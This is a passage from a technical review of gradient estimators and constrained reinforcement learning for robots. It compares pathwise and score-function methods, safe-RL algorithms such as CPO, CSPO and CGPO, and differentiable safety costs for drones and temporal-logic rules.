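In the friction task, one object drags another towards a goal, and the motion changes abruptly when the objects begin to slip. Pathwise training and inverse-variance weighting both stalled at this point. Onoda and colleagues retuned AoBG because its original setting had prevented it from using the pathwise gradients effectively. With 100 samples, the retuned AoBG matched DDCG's success, but with five samples it did worse unless they retuned it again.

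The controller in the tennis experiment had 21 parameters. The two methods that check for jumps kept improving after the others stalled, and both reached the same final performance. The comparison used four repetitions.

### Robot tasks with stiffer contact

The other three tasks were CartPole (a cart balancing a pole), the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Onoda and colleagues raised the contact stiffness 50-fold on Hopper and 10-fold on Ant to make hidden bias more likely. They tested IVW-H instead of DDCG on these tasks. IVW-H is a version of inverse-variance weighting with a separate weight for each time step and each component of the action.

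IVW-H simulates many copies of the robot in parallel and measures how much each kind of gradient varies between copies at each step. It combines the gradients with respect to the actions, then backpropagates the result through the policy network. This requires no extra simulation, so it takes about as long as pathwise training.

Separate weights help when the pathwise variance differs greatly between steps. Suppose that it is 0.01 at one step and 100 at another, while the score-function variance is 1 at both. A single weight on the pathwise gradient must be small because of the noisy step, and the total variance of the mixture is 1.96. Separate weights use mostly the pathwise gradient at the first step and mostly the score-function gradient at the second, which reduces the total to 1.00.

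The comparison also included a method that Son, Zheng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Gradient Informed Proximal Policy Optimization*, known as GI-PPO or GIPPO. It does not average two gradients. For each sampled action a, it computes a slightly better action,

a + α∇A,

where A is the advantage, the amount by which the action's expected return exceeds the policy's average. Here α is a step size. The algorithm trains the policy to imitate the improved actions, then makes an ordinary PPO update. It reduces α if the advantage curves too sharply, which indicates high variance, or if PPO's own estimate says that the new actions are worse, which indicates bias. It also reduces α when the pathwise step has used up too much of the change that PPO allows in one update.

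On CartPole, every method except the score-function estimator reached similar rewards. On Ant, IVW-H did best, while AoBG, plain inverse-variance weighting and GIPPO were roughly equal. The pathwise and score-function estimators each did poorly there on their own. On Hopper, the score-function estimator beat the pathwise one and GIPPO failed to learn. AoBG and plain inverse-variance weighting did well, and IVW-H did better. With the original contact stiffness, GIPPO and both forms of inverse-variance weighting learned reliably.

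Mixing the two gradients does not always help. In Son and colleagues' own tests with ordinary contact stiffness, pathwise training in short windows beat GIPPO on both Ant and Hopper. They attribute the Ant result to the limit that PPO places on each update. When they relaxed that limit, GIPPO outperformed the pathwise method, but PPO was less able to correct a bad step.

### Hidden bias or plain variance

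Suh and colleagues argue that hidden bias is a serious obstacle. In their wall, friction and tennis tasks, pathwise training settled on worse solutions while the measured variance stayed low, rather than just learning slowly, as high variance would suggest. They suggest that this may explain why score-function methods have succeeded on robots where pathwise methods struggled. Paulus and colleagues likewise name wrong gradients from contact discontinuities as one of two basic problems with simulator gradients. The other is that contact gradients are zero when objects do not touch.

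Son and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated traffic, where one automated car had to control the speed of the human-driven cars behind it. Lane changes are discrete, so pathwise gradients omit their effect. Pathwise training performed about as well as the other baselines with two or four lanes but poorly with ten.

Onoda and colleagues reproduced several of the failures in these small tasks and accept that hidden bias causes them. But they conclude that in standard robot tasks, controlling variance often matters more. Their main evidence is a test of AoBG on the stiffened versions of Ant and Hopper with tolerances from 10 to 1 million. If hidden bias were limiting inverse-variance weighting, some tolerance should have corrected it and raised rewards. None did, and performance generally improved as the tolerance grew and AoBG behaved more like plain inverse-variance weighting.

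Work on humanoid robots also suggests that high gradient variance hinders training. Aditya and colleagues averaged over nearby states at stiff contacts to reduce this variance, and training then reached rewards comparable to PPO's with less than a tenth of the samples. *∇Mimic* (2026) reports stable humanoid training using exact contact gradients and thousands of parallel simulations. It links earlier failures to very large derivatives near contact that accumulate over long windows, the same explanation Georgiev and colleagues give.

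The evidence for variance is weaker than it first appears. AoBG detects bias by comparing the pathwise estimate with a score-function estimate, and Onoda and colleagues show that this check becomes less precise as the number of parameters grows. AoBG's failure to help on Ant could therefore mean that there was little bias or that AoBG could not detect it. Running DDCG on the same task would have been a stronger test. The humanoid result is also ambiguous, because averaging the states changes the simulated motion as well as the variance. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of differentiable simulators, points out that smoothing the physics at each step generally gives a different problem from smoothing the outcome of the whole run.

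The two positions are compatible if the tasks differ in how often the important events occur. A walking robot's feet hit the ground many times in every run, so even a small batch contains many contacts, and their large derivatives show up in the measured variance. Near the edge of a wall, only a few throws show the jump, and their pathwise gradients don't record it. By this reasoning, a rare collision with an obstacle resembles the wall task more than the walking task, but no experiment here tested a collision cost.

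### Rare collisions and misleading rewards

High reward is poor evidence that a gradient is accurate, because an inaccurate gradient can still improve the policy. For example, GIPPO outperformed the other methods in the multi-lane traffic tasks, even though Son and colleagues describe the pathwise gradients there as highly biased.

Rewards are even less informative about rare collisions. Suppose a robot earns 5,000 points per run and loses 100 for each collision. If it collides once in 1,000 runs, collisions reduce its average reward by 0.1 points. If training raised the collision rate tenfold, the average would fall by only another 0.9 points, too little to notice on a typical learning curve. A gradient that ignored collisions could therefore produce an excellent reward curve.

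A policy can also score well while behaving wrongly when the event is common. When Aditya and colleagues trained a humanoid to copy a jump, the PPO policy kept both feet on the ground, yet its average position error was 18.0 centimetres, slightly lower than the 18.6 centimetres of their own method.

The methods that did well on reward could wrongly estimate a gradient of 0 for a collision flag. If IVW-H uses gradients only from the flag, the pathwise gradient and its variance are both 0 at every step. The pathwise gradient then gets all the weight whenever the score-function variance is positive, so the mixture is 0. AoBG could make the same mistake if its tolerance were chosen for a reward task. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the true slope in the running example is only 0.00337, so even the tolerance of 1 used for CartPole would allow an estimate of 0.

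DDCG would avoid this bias, but the pathwise gradients would not improve its estimate. At the same failure rate, about 90% of batches of 100 runs contain no collision. Every cost and gradient in these batches is 0, so the test passes and both estimators return 0. When a batch contains a collision, the costs vary but the pathwise gradients do not, so DDCG switches to the score-function estimate. If both estimates come from the same runs, DDCG's result therefore equals the score-function estimate in every batch, and it still needs about 100,000 runs to reduce the standard error to 10% of the slope.

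## Constrained training and errors in the constraint gradient

A constrained algorithm uses the constraint gradient either to predict how a step will change the safety cost or, after scaling it by a multiplier, to choose the direction of the policy update. The same gradient error causes different problems in each case.

### One step in the running example

The robot aims 1.645 units short of the boundary, so 5% of its runs are unsafe. Suppose the limit is now 6% and the algorithm considers aiming 0.2 units closer because the reward is higher there. That would make 7.4% of runs unsafe, so the algorithm should reject the step. It has to estimate the new share of unsafe runs by adding 0.2 times the slope to the current share.

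| Slope used | Predicted share of unsafe runs | Standard error with 100 cost evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 5.0% | 0 |
| Score-function | 7.1% on average | 0.9 percentage points |
| Measure-valued | 7.1% on average | 0.5 percentage points |
| Exact | 7.1% | None |

The standard errors are calculated from the standard deviation of a single estimate, which is 0.457 for the score-function method (100 runs) and 0.175 for the measure-valued method (50 pairs). At these sample sizes, the score-function estimate would lead to wrongly approving the step in about 11% of batches, and the measure-valued estimate in about 1.4%. More data would make both errors rarer, but the pathwise estimate leads to approval every time, regardless of the number of runs.

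Even with the exact slope, the prediction is 0.36 points too low, because the risk rises faster as the robot gets closer. That error is within the curvature bound ½ε‖δ‖², which is 0.41 points. The error with the pathwise gradient is 2.4 points, about six times the bound. The constraint value here is twice differentiable, so the bound fails only because the gradient is wrong.

These figures treat the current 5% share of unsafe runs as known. If the algorithm estimates that share from 100 runs, the estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points and will exceed the 6% limit in 23% of batches, even though the true share does not. Taking the score-function slope from the same runs increases the prediction's standard error to 3.1 points, because an extra unsafe run raises both the measured share and the measured slope. Close to the limit, an algorithm with an unbiased gradient therefore gains more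 from a better estimate of the current share than from a better estimate of the slope.

### Errors that a multiplier can absorb

The algorithm now uses a multiplier instead of a prediction. In this example, the reward rises by 1 for each unit the robot moves closer, the policy's step size is 0.01 and the multiplier's is 1. With the exact gradient, training settles at the 6% risk limit. The slope of the risk there is 0.119, so the multiplier that balances the reward is 1/0.119, or about 8.4.

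With the pathwise gradient, the policy update is

θ ← θ + 0.01 (1 − λ × 0).

The multiplier λ rises as it should once the share of unsafe runs passes 6%, but it has no effect on the policy. After 200 updates, λ has reached about 46, the robot aims 0.355 units beyond the boundary, and 64% of its runs are unsafe. A faster or better-controlled multiplier, such as the PID version by Stooke and colleagues, would not help, because it would still be multiplying a constraint gradient estimate of zero.

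A multiplier can, however, compensate for a gradient that is only too small. For the cost that equals 1 plus the depth of the intrusion, the pathwise slope at the original aim is 0.05, while the true slope is 0.153. If the limit equals the cost at that aim, the multiplier settles at 20 instead of 6.5, and the policy still meets the limit. An algorithm that relies on predictions has no such feedback within a step and would allow a step about three times as long as it should be.

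This correction works so well because the example has only one parameter. A network has thousands, and the pathwise error can be large for some and absent for others. A single multiplier cannot correct all of these errors, so the policy may meet the limit but lose more reward than necessary. If the estimated gradient points the wrong way, as in the bouncing-ball simulators, a rising multiplier increases the constraint cost.

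The multiplier also scales noise. At the 6% limit, a score-function estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of 0.048, which the multiplier of 8.4 increases to 0.40, compared with a reward slope of 1. This noise mostly averages out over many small updates, but the pathwise error does not.

### Bias from using one batch twice

Two unbiased estimates can still produce a biased update if the algorithm multiplies them together. This happens with the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the square of the violation to the ordinary multiplier term. Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad used it because training with a multiplier alone needs a form of local convexity that their numerical examples seldom had. Writing B̂ for the measured violation (the estimated cost minus the limit) and ĝ for the estimated constraint gradient, the safety part of the update is

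(λ + ρB̂) ĝ,

where ρ is a fixed penalty weight. If B̂ and ĝ come from the same batch, the average of their product is

E[B̂ĝ] = E[B̂] E[ĝ] + Cov(B̂, ĝ).

The covariance does not appear in the exact update. Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad prove that it adds a steady drift to training, equal to ρ times the covariance, no matter how small the step size is. The drift is of order 1/N for batches of N steps.

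For a yes-or-no cost and the score-function estimator, the covariance has a simple form. If p is the probability of an unsafe run and g the true gradient, a batch of N independent runs gives

Cov(B̂, ĝ) = (1 − p) g / N.

The penalty therefore acts as if the violation were larger by (1 − p)/N. At the 6% limit, that is 9.4 percentage points with 10 runs and about 0.09 points with 1,000. The drift pushes towards safety. An adjustable multiplier can offset it by settling at a lower value, as long as that value isn't negative. With a graded cost C, the covariance is (∇E[C²] − J_C∇J_C)/N, which usually points in a different direction from the constraint gradient, so a single multiplier can't cancel it.

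The ordinary Lagrangian update avoids the problem when batches are independent, because its multiplier depends only on earlier batches. Measuring the violation and the gradient on separate runs would also remove the covariance but leave fewer runs for each estimate.

Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad wanted an algorithm that could learn from one continuous run and follow a system that changes over time, so they needed small batches. They estimated gradients with their frozen phantoms, and found that the bias of those gradients had a negligible effect even with batches of five steps. The covariance was the main source of bias. Averaging the measured violation over all past batches removes it in the long run, but such an average responds ever more slowly to change. They therefore used exponential smoothing:

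B̂ ← B̂ + δ (new measurement − B̂).

The test used a system with two states, three actions and two constraints, with batches of 10 steps and a penalty weight of 100. A change in the transition probabilities partway through lowered the best achievable reward from 111.8 to 44.5. With δ = 1, which means no smoothing, the algorithm adapted quickly but with a large bias. Lowering δ to 0.5 and 0.1 reduced the bias but slowed the adaptation.

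### Score-function methods near the limit

Most safe reinforcement learning algorithms for neural networks use score-function gradients. The algorithm by Achiam and colleagues, usually called CPO, predicts the cost of a new policy π′ from runs of the current policy π:

J_C(π′) ≈ J_C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)) A_C(s, a)].

Here γ is the discount factor and A_C, the cost advantage, is how much an action's expected future cost exceeds the policy's average in that state. Differentiating the right-hand side at the current policy gives a score-function gradient with A_C in place of the raw cost. The critic that estimates A_C acts as a baseline and reduces noise, but its errors can add bias.

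CPO limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each step, which measures how much the action probabilities change. If the disturbance in the running example came from the policy itself, the step of 0.2 would have a divergence of 0.02. If CPO predicts that no step within the permitted divergence will satisfy the cost limit, it ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can. Zhao and colleagues note that CPO, unlike Lagrangian methods, has a guaranteed bound on the worst-case violation.

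Lagrangian PPO (PPO-Lag) is a simpler method that adds a multiplier to PPO, which discourages large policy changes by clipping the probability ratio. As in other multiplier methods, the multiplier responds late to a breach, which tends to make the cost oscillate around the limit.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tried to shorten this delay by using the length of the constraint gradient. Under the linear prediction, the shortest step that removes a violation B is

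Δθ = −B ∇J_C / ‖∇J_C‖².

A given violation needs a short step where the cost changes steeply and a long one where it changes slowly. Their method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, or CSPO, aims to remove a fraction α of the violation at a time. It does this by raising the multiplier temporarily while the policy is over the limit:

effective multiplier = λ + αB/‖∇J_C‖².

Once the policy is back within the limit, the extra term vanishes, so the correction does not change which policies solve the original problem.

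This makes the algorithm more sensitive to gradient noise, because it now depends on the length of the gradient as well as its direction. Noise makes an estimated gradient longer on average, because its expected squared length is the true squared length plus the variances of all its components. If those variances total nine times the true squared length, the extra term is only about a tenth of its intended size. A batch with almost no unsafe events can have the opposite effect, since it may give a gradient close to zero and therefore a very large weight.

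As safeguards, Belouadah and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator of the weight 1/‖∇J_C‖², restrict the weight to a fixed range and average it over successive updates. They acknowledge that the method needs accurate cost gradients and that estimates of these gradients may be noisy when costs are sparse or discontinuous.

They compared CSPO with 11 other algorithms on nine simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. Five tasks penalise excessive speed and four penalise entering unsafe regions, all with a cost limit of 25. The table gives the reward and, in brackets, the cost at the end of training for four of the tasks.

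| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (navigation) | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| CarButton (navigation) | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.85 (33.3) |
| Ant (speed limit) | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,056 (19.6) |
| Hopper (speed limit) | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,639 (28.1) |

CPO exceeded the limit on three of these tasks, by about a third on CarButton. Its theoretical guarantee bounds the size of violations but doesn't rule them out, and it depends on idealised assumptions that sampled advantages don't meet. CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, but it didn't always get the highest score. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it scored 2,008, while another algorithm scored 2,871 within the limit.

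CSPO also recovered from breaches faster than PPO-Lag on every task. On Ant it took about 5 training epochs on average, compared with 14 for PPO-Lag, and on PointGoal about 3 compared with 7. But CSPO didn't always breach the limit in fewer epochs. On Ant both algorithms breached it in about 122 epochs, and on PointButton, another navigation task, CSPO breached it in 104 and PPO-Lag in 83. APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty without scaling it by the gradient's length, recovered faster than CSPO on three of the nine tasks.

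Setting α to zero turns CSPO into PPO-Lag, so comparing them tests the correction fairly directly. Belouadah and colleagues did not measure how accurate the cost gradients were. The improvement on the navigation tasks suggests that the safeguards worked despite the noise in those tasks, but it does not show how much noise there was.

### A constrained method with pathwise gradients

The main example of the opposite approach is Constrained Gradient-based Policy Optimization (CGPO), an algorithm by Dai and colleagues. CGPO predicts the next policy's reward and cost with the linear formula from the running example, and it computes both gradients by differentiating through a simulator.

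At each update, CGPO looks for the step δ with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

J_C(θ) + δ · ∇J_C(θ) ≤ b and ‖δ‖² ≤ r²,

where r is the radius of the trust region. There are three cases:

- If the linear prediction puts every step within the radius over the limit, the algorithm takes a full-length step in the direction that reduces the cost fastest.
- If it puts every step within the limit, the algorithm takes a full-length step in the direction that increases the reward fastest.
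- Otherwise the edge of the permitted set crosses the trust region. The algorithm then combines the two gradients, with weights that it calculates from a formula.

Dai and colleagues prove that, starting from a safe policy, the new cost is at most b + ½εr², where ε is again the largest curvature of the cost along the step. The reward can fall by at most a similar amount. Since ε is unknown in practice, the algorithm adjusts the radius r after each update, using the ratio of the policy's distance from the limit to the error in the predicted cost. If the ratio is low, the error is large compared with the remaining margin, and the algorithm shrinks the radius by about 11%. If this ratio and a similar one for the reward are both high, it enlarges the radius by about 12%.

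This check offers some protection against a wrong gradient, because it compares the prediction with the cost that the new policy actually incurs. In the running example it would reveal that the pathwise forecast was too low. But a smaller radius doesn't correct the gradient. The robot would still move towards the boundary in shorter steps, and once over the limit it would need the full-length recovery step, which is

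−r ∇J_C / ‖∇J_C‖.

If the pathwise gradient is zero, this is zero divided by zero. If a critic or rounding error added a tiny slope, the division would scale it up to a full-length step, whether or not it pointed towards safety.

To limit the growth of derivatives in long runs, CGPO uses SHAC's short windows, with 10 steps in each, and separate critics for reward and cost. The critics take the time step as an input because the future cost in a finite run depends on how many steps remain.

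Dai and colleagues tested the method on four robots in Brax, a differentiable simulator. None of the safety costs jumps.

| Task | Cost at each step | Limit per run |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Minus the square of the cart's position | −50 over 300 steps |
| Reacher | Square of the fingertip's position | 400 over 300 steps |
| HalfCheetah | Speed | 400 over 200 steps |
| Ant | Speed | 1,000 over 300 steps |

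The speed limits are half the speed of a robot trained without constraints. The CartPole limit forces the cart away from the centre, where it would otherwise stay. Dai and colleagues say that these constraints may have little physical meaning but are adequate for testing algorithms.

They counted how often the policy broke the limit during updates close to it. The count allows a small margin because the measured cost is noisy. The table shows the share of these updates that broke the limit for five of the seven algorithms.

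| Algorithm | Gradient | Update rule | CartPole | Reacher | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGPO | Pathwise | Prediction and trust region | 4% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| CPO | Score-function | Prediction and trust region | 6% | 31% | – | 25% |
| APPO | Score-function | Multiplier and quadratic penalty | 7% | 46% | 18% | 10% |
| PDO | Score-function | Multiplier | 12% | 64% | 75% | 52% |
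| SHAC-Lag | Pathwise | Multiplier | 46% | 51% | 66% | 58% |

CPO has no figure for HalfCheetah because it never found a good policy within the limit. CGPO had the lowest rate on every task and needed the fewest simulation steps. On CartPole it took 1.8 million steps to converge, compared with 6.7 million for CPO.

The last two rows show that pathwise gradients alone do not explain this result. PDO and SHAC-Lag both use an ordinary multiplier, but PDO uses score-function gradients and SHAC-Lag uses pathwise ones. SHAC-Lag broke the limit less often than PDO on Reacher and HalfCheetah but more often on CartPole and Ant. SHAC-Lag and CGPO use the same kind of gradient, so the large difference between them comes mainly from the update rule. Dai and colleagues attribute SHAC-Lag's oscillations to the multiplier's delayed response.

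### Using a learned model for the gradient

CGPO can also work without a differentiable simulator. A variant called MB-CGPO trains a small neural network to predict the next state, reward and cost from the current state and action. It generates runs with this network and differentiates through them.

Dai and colleagues tried the variant on two tasks. One was a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, in a version of the simulator that gives poor derivatives. The other was a point moving along a line, with a cost that jumps at every whole number:

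c(x) = (⌊x⌋/10)² + 0.1 + 0.1 sin(8x/π),

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. The variant improved the reward on both tasks and kept to the limits.

A smooth network trained on a cost with jumps acts as a surrogate for that cost, because it turns each jump into a ramp. The ramp's width, and so the balance between bias and variance, depends on the network and its training data rather than on the designer's choice. The jumps in this test were also mild. They add 0.01 to the cost at x = 1 and 0.09 at x = 5, while the limit allows an average of 0.08 per step. A collision flag would jump from 0 to 1, often where training data is sparse. Dai and colleagues report training curves for these tasks but not the accuracy of the learned gradients.

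### What the comparisons isolate

Dai and colleagues attribute most of CGPO's success to its accurate predictions. They compared CGPO's linear forecast with the advantage-based forecast used by CPO at four stages of training, using steps of equal length. The advantage-based forecast was off by more than 100% of the actual change in cost, while CGPO's error was much smaller. CGPO's errors were larger on HalfCheetah than in a simple test problem, which they attribute to the robot's less differentiable physics.

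However, the two forecasts differ in more than the gradient estimator. The advantage-based forecast uses a discounted, infinite horizon, which can cause an error of 100% on its own. Suppose a change of policy makes a robot drift, so that its cost at step t rises by 0.001t. Over a run of 100 steps, numbered 0 to 99, the total cost rises by 4.95. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total over an infinite future rises by 9.9. A perfect forecast of the discounted cost would therefore overstate the rise in the cost that the limit applies to by 100%. This error does not come from the score-function estimator, which works equally well for finite, undiscounted costs.

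An appendix to the paper comes closer to a fair test, using the same linear forecast with both kinds of gradient on a point moving along a line with a smooth cost. The errors below are multiples of the actual change in cost, so 1 means 100%. Each range covers five step sizes.

| Steps per run | Score-function forecast | Pathwise forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32–12 | 0.003–0.14 |
| 10 | 3.1–65 | 0.002–0.03 |
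| 100 | 36–202 | 0.001–0.04 |
| 200 | 36–71 | 0.002–0.10 |

The pathwise method was far more accurate, as expected in theory when the cost and physics are smooth. But the size of the advantage depends on how Dai and colleagues set up the score-function method. They used no baseline and multiplied the cost of the whole run by the sum of all its scores. The cost function adds a constant 0.1 per step, or 10 over a 100-step run, whatever the policy does. Multiplying that constant by the sum of 100 random scores adds a lot of noise and no information, and a baseline would remove this noise.

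Dai and colleagues also explain the errors differently, arguing that the score-function method can't capture how a change in the policy alters the states visited later, because it doesn't use the derivatives of the physics. But the formula they used weights the whole run's cost by every action's score, so it includes the effect of early actions on later states and gives the correct gradient on average. The errors therefore come from variance, which a baseline or more runs would reduce.

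The same appendix describes a version of CGPO that was trained with score-function gradients and made slow, unstable progress. This version appears to have used the noisier estimator for both the reward and the cost, so the reward gradient alone could have caused the poor results.

None of these studies changes only the estimator of the safety gradient during training. Such an experiment would keep the reward gradient, the update rule and the number of simulated runs the same, give the score-function method a baseline, and use two versions of the safety cost, one smooth and one with jumps. Dai and colleagues compared the two estimators only on smooth problems, where the pathwise method omits no boundary term.

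## Robots trained with differentiable safety costs and filters

Pathwise gradients need a safety cost without jumps, so designers must remove any jumps before using these gradients on a robot. They can score distance instead of collisions, turn yes-or-no rules into graded ones, or add a filter that replaces unsafe actions before the robot takes them. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) scored distance in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*. They trained a quadrotor drone under an explicit safety limit and then flew it.

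### Scoring distance instead of collisions

The drone has to reach a target among four vertical cylinders, each with a radius of 0.7 metres. The policy receives the position and size of every cylinder and adds no noise to its actions, so the randomness comes from the layout, the starting state and the target. The simulator models only free flight, so a drone that enters a cylinder flies through it, but it incurs a cost.

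The cost depends on s, the distance from the drone's centre to the nearest cylinder's surface, which is negative inside the cylinder. With the training settings it is approximately

c = exp(−4s) outside and c = 1 + tanh(−s) inside,

with the join at the surface rounded off. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the cost never exceeds 2.

| Distance from the surface | Cost | Rise in cost per metre closer |
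|---|---|---|
| 1 m outside | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 m outside | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 0.26 m outside | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| At the surface | 0.97 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 m inside | 1.46 | 0.8 |

The ceiling keeps the multiplier stable. Tan and colleagues also tried the cost from an earlier method, B2N, which keeps growing with the depth of the intrusion. With that cost, a deep intrusion raised the multiplier a lot, while a safe flight hardly lowered it, and the multiplier grew throughout training without settling.

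To turn the costs of a flight's T steps into one number, they used a log-mean-exp average:

C = (1/κ) log[(exp(κc₁) + … + exp(κc_T)) / T].

The log-mean-exp is close to the ordinary mean for small κ and approaches the maximum as κ grows. Training used κ = 20 and flights of 300 steps. If a flight has a cost of 1 on ten steps and 0 on the rest, its ordinary mean is 0.03 but its log-mean-exp is 0.83. The gradient also concentrates on the worst steps. A step whose cost is 0.1 below the worst gets about 14% as much weight as the worst step, and one that is 0.5 below gets almost none.

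The log-mean-exp never exceeds the highest step cost, and is lower by at most log(300)/20, or 0.285. Its limit in training was 0.35, so in a flight that meets this limit, no step has a cost above 0.635 and the drone stays at least 11 centimetres from every cylinder.

However, the limit applies to the combined score of a batch of 256 flights, calculated using a second log-mean-exp with κ = 5. This lower κ brings the result closer to an ordinary mean. If 97.5% of flights score 0.3 and the other 2.5% hit a cylinder and score 0.8, the combined score is 0.35, so a policy that collides in one flight out of 40 would still meet the limit.

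Tan and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, training keeps returning to policies that exceed the limit by no more than that tolerance. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the constraint gradient stay above a minimum length where the limit is broken or nearly broken. A collision flag would violate this condition, because in a fixed scene with no noise its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

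### The simulated comparison

The main test had 10,240 scenarios, with 64 layouts and 160 start-target pairs in each layout. Every scenario had an obstacle in the way. B2N trains with a fixed penalty for coming close to obstacles, and Tan and colleagues ran it with both pathwise gradients and PPO. They also trained their own method with fixed weights instead of the multiplier. In the table, clearance is the distance that 95% of flights kept from the obstacles, and task cost measures how far the drone departed from the intended speed and smoothness.

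| Method | Collisions | Reached target | Clearance | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 0.44% | 100% | 1.8 cm | 1.17 |
| B2N, pathwise | 0.00% | 100% | 66.5 cm | 1.70 |
| B2N, PPO | 0.18% | 90.5% | 50.4 cm | 3.48 |
| CGPO, limit 5 | 4.12% | 10.3% | 4.2 cm | 6.40 |
| CGPO, limit 40 | 92.75% | 97.7% | −66.4 cm | 0.52 |
| Fixed weight 4 | 99.23% | 100% | −66.2 cm | 0.34 |
| Fixed weight 16 | 8.66% | 67.9% | −4.4 cm | 6.76 |
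| Fixed weight 32 | 0.29% | 19.4% | 8.1 cm | 12.05 |

One policy collides in 99% of flights but has a 100% success rate, because a flight can pass through a cylinder and still count as reaching the target.

B2N with pathwise gradients was the safest method. The proposed method had 45 collisions, but its task cost was 31% lower because its flights passed closer to the obstacles. It also failed to meet its own limit in this test, where flights averaged a log-mean-exp of 0.57. The test was harder than training because every route was obstructed and flights lasted twice as long.

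With eight obstacles and narrower gaps, the ranking changed, and the proposed method reached the target in 99.0% of 2,112 scenarios, compared with 58.3% for B2N. Neither method was safe in these scenarios. In 5% of flights, the drone went at least 19 centimetres into an obstacle with the proposed method and at least 38 centimetres with B2N.

The learned multiplier settled at 2.29, yet training with a fixed weight of 4 produced almost nothing but collisions. The final weight therefore can't explain the difference. The multiplier started at 8, so the policy probably learned to fly around obstacles while the weight was high and kept doing so as the weight decreased.

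CGPO did badly because its limit applies to the sum of the costs over a flight. A drone that spends 1.1 seconds half a metre from a cylinder uses up a limit of 5 without any danger, whereas a limit of 40 allows about a second inside a cylinder. Tan and colleagues measured how well each way of combining a flight's costs separates colliding flights from safe ones, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen colliding flight scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It was 0.998 for the log-mean-exp and 0.697 for the sum. The exact maximum scored 1.000 because a flight collides exactly when its smallest distance is negative. This test doesn't measure how accurate the gradients of these quantities are.

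The two B2N rows are the closest to a comparison of gradient estimators, since they use the same penalty and task. But the PPO version also used random actions and a critic, and the penalty was smooth, which favours pathwise gradients.

### From the simulator to a physical drone

Tan and colleagues next ran the policy in Gazebo, a more realistic robot simulator, without further training. Across 100 flights, the average deepest intrusion rose from 0.1 millimetres to 19 millimetres, and the worst was 97 millimetres.

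They then flew a physical drone, tracked by motion-capture cameras. It repeated a tenth of the Gazebo cases, with no intrusions in any of them. On a separate circuit around four cylinders, with gaps as narrow as 1.01 metres, it reached all 12 targets. It had no collisions on 11 of the 12 legs, but on the other it went up to 8 centimetres into an obstacle. The policy steered around virtual cylinders, and the physical obstacles only approximated their shape.

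These distances are measured from the drone's centre, so a drone of ordinary size would crash at a clearance of 1.8 centimetres. Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles in the policy's input to allow for such errors.

The flights are good evidence that pathwise gradients can train a policy to keep its distance from obstacles. They don't test discontinuous costs or physics. The simulated drone never bounces off anything, and its cost is continuous even at the surface of a cylinder, so there is no boundary term for the pathwise gradient to omit.

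### Softened rules about timing

Some safety rules concern the order of events. For example, a robot arm that hands parts to a person might have to stay out of the person's reach until it has picked up a part. Signal temporal logic expresses such rules as formulas and gives each motion a robustness score, which is positive if the motion obeys the rule and negative if the motion breaks it. The score is built from nested minima and maxima. For this rule, the smallest safety margin is computed up to each moment at which the arm might pick up the part, and the score is the largest of these values.

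Minima and maxima over time are continuous, but their gradients depend on a single moment, and which moment that is can change abruptly. Designers therefore smooth them, often with a log-sum-exp, which is a log-mean-exp without the division by T. According to *STLCG++* (2025), deep learning practitioners commonly start with heavy smoothing and reduce it towards the end of training.

*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this smoothing can give an unsafe motion a passing score. If n values tie for the maximum, the log-sum-exp is too high by at least log(n)/β, where β controls the smoothing. Suppose the arm enters the forbidden zone by 0.1 units before any of 100 possible pick-up times, so all 100 values are −0.1. With β = 20, the smoothed maximum is −0.1 + 0.23 = 0.13, and the motion appears safe.

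Dividing by the number of values removes this error and gives the log-mean-exp, which is never above the true maximum. A low estimate is cautious for a robustness score, where high is good, but for a cost such as the drone's it understates the worst moment.

Another weakness of the corrected version is that it splits the gradient between the violation and the many moments that score nearly as badly while the arm waits at the edge of the zone. In a simulated task with a seven-joint arm, the weight on the moments of violation fell from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds. Most of the gradient then went to moments when the arm was obeying the rule.

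Damera and colleagues replaced the exponential weights with sparsemax weights, which are exactly zero for values far enough from the extreme. If k violating moments are worse than all the others by a gap Δ, their combined weight is at least the smaller of 1 and kΔ/γ, where γ sets the amount of smoothing. This bound doesn't depend on the number of other moments, and in the arm task the combined weight stayed at 1. When they planned a path for a simulated wheeled robot, a path that broke the rule still satisfied the log-sum-exp constraint, while planning with the sparsemax constraint produced one that obeyed the rule. They optimised individual motions in simulation and did not train a policy.

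Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, did train policies, using a related logic in which each condition is either true or false. A small state machine tracks how much of the rule the robot has completed. To make the state machine differentiable, they replaced each condition's true-or-false value with a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the margin by which the condition holds. The machine can then be in several states at once, each with some probability.

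This gradient is useful mainly near the boundary of a condition, where the probability has a slope of 0.25. At a margin of 10, the slope is about 0.00005. In one example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has to stop in a parking area before it reaches grass. Any constant deceleration between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared succeeds, but over most of that range the gradient is so small that noise could push the policy the wrong way. Bozkurt and colleagues argue that this makes the low variance of pathwise gradients especially valuable.

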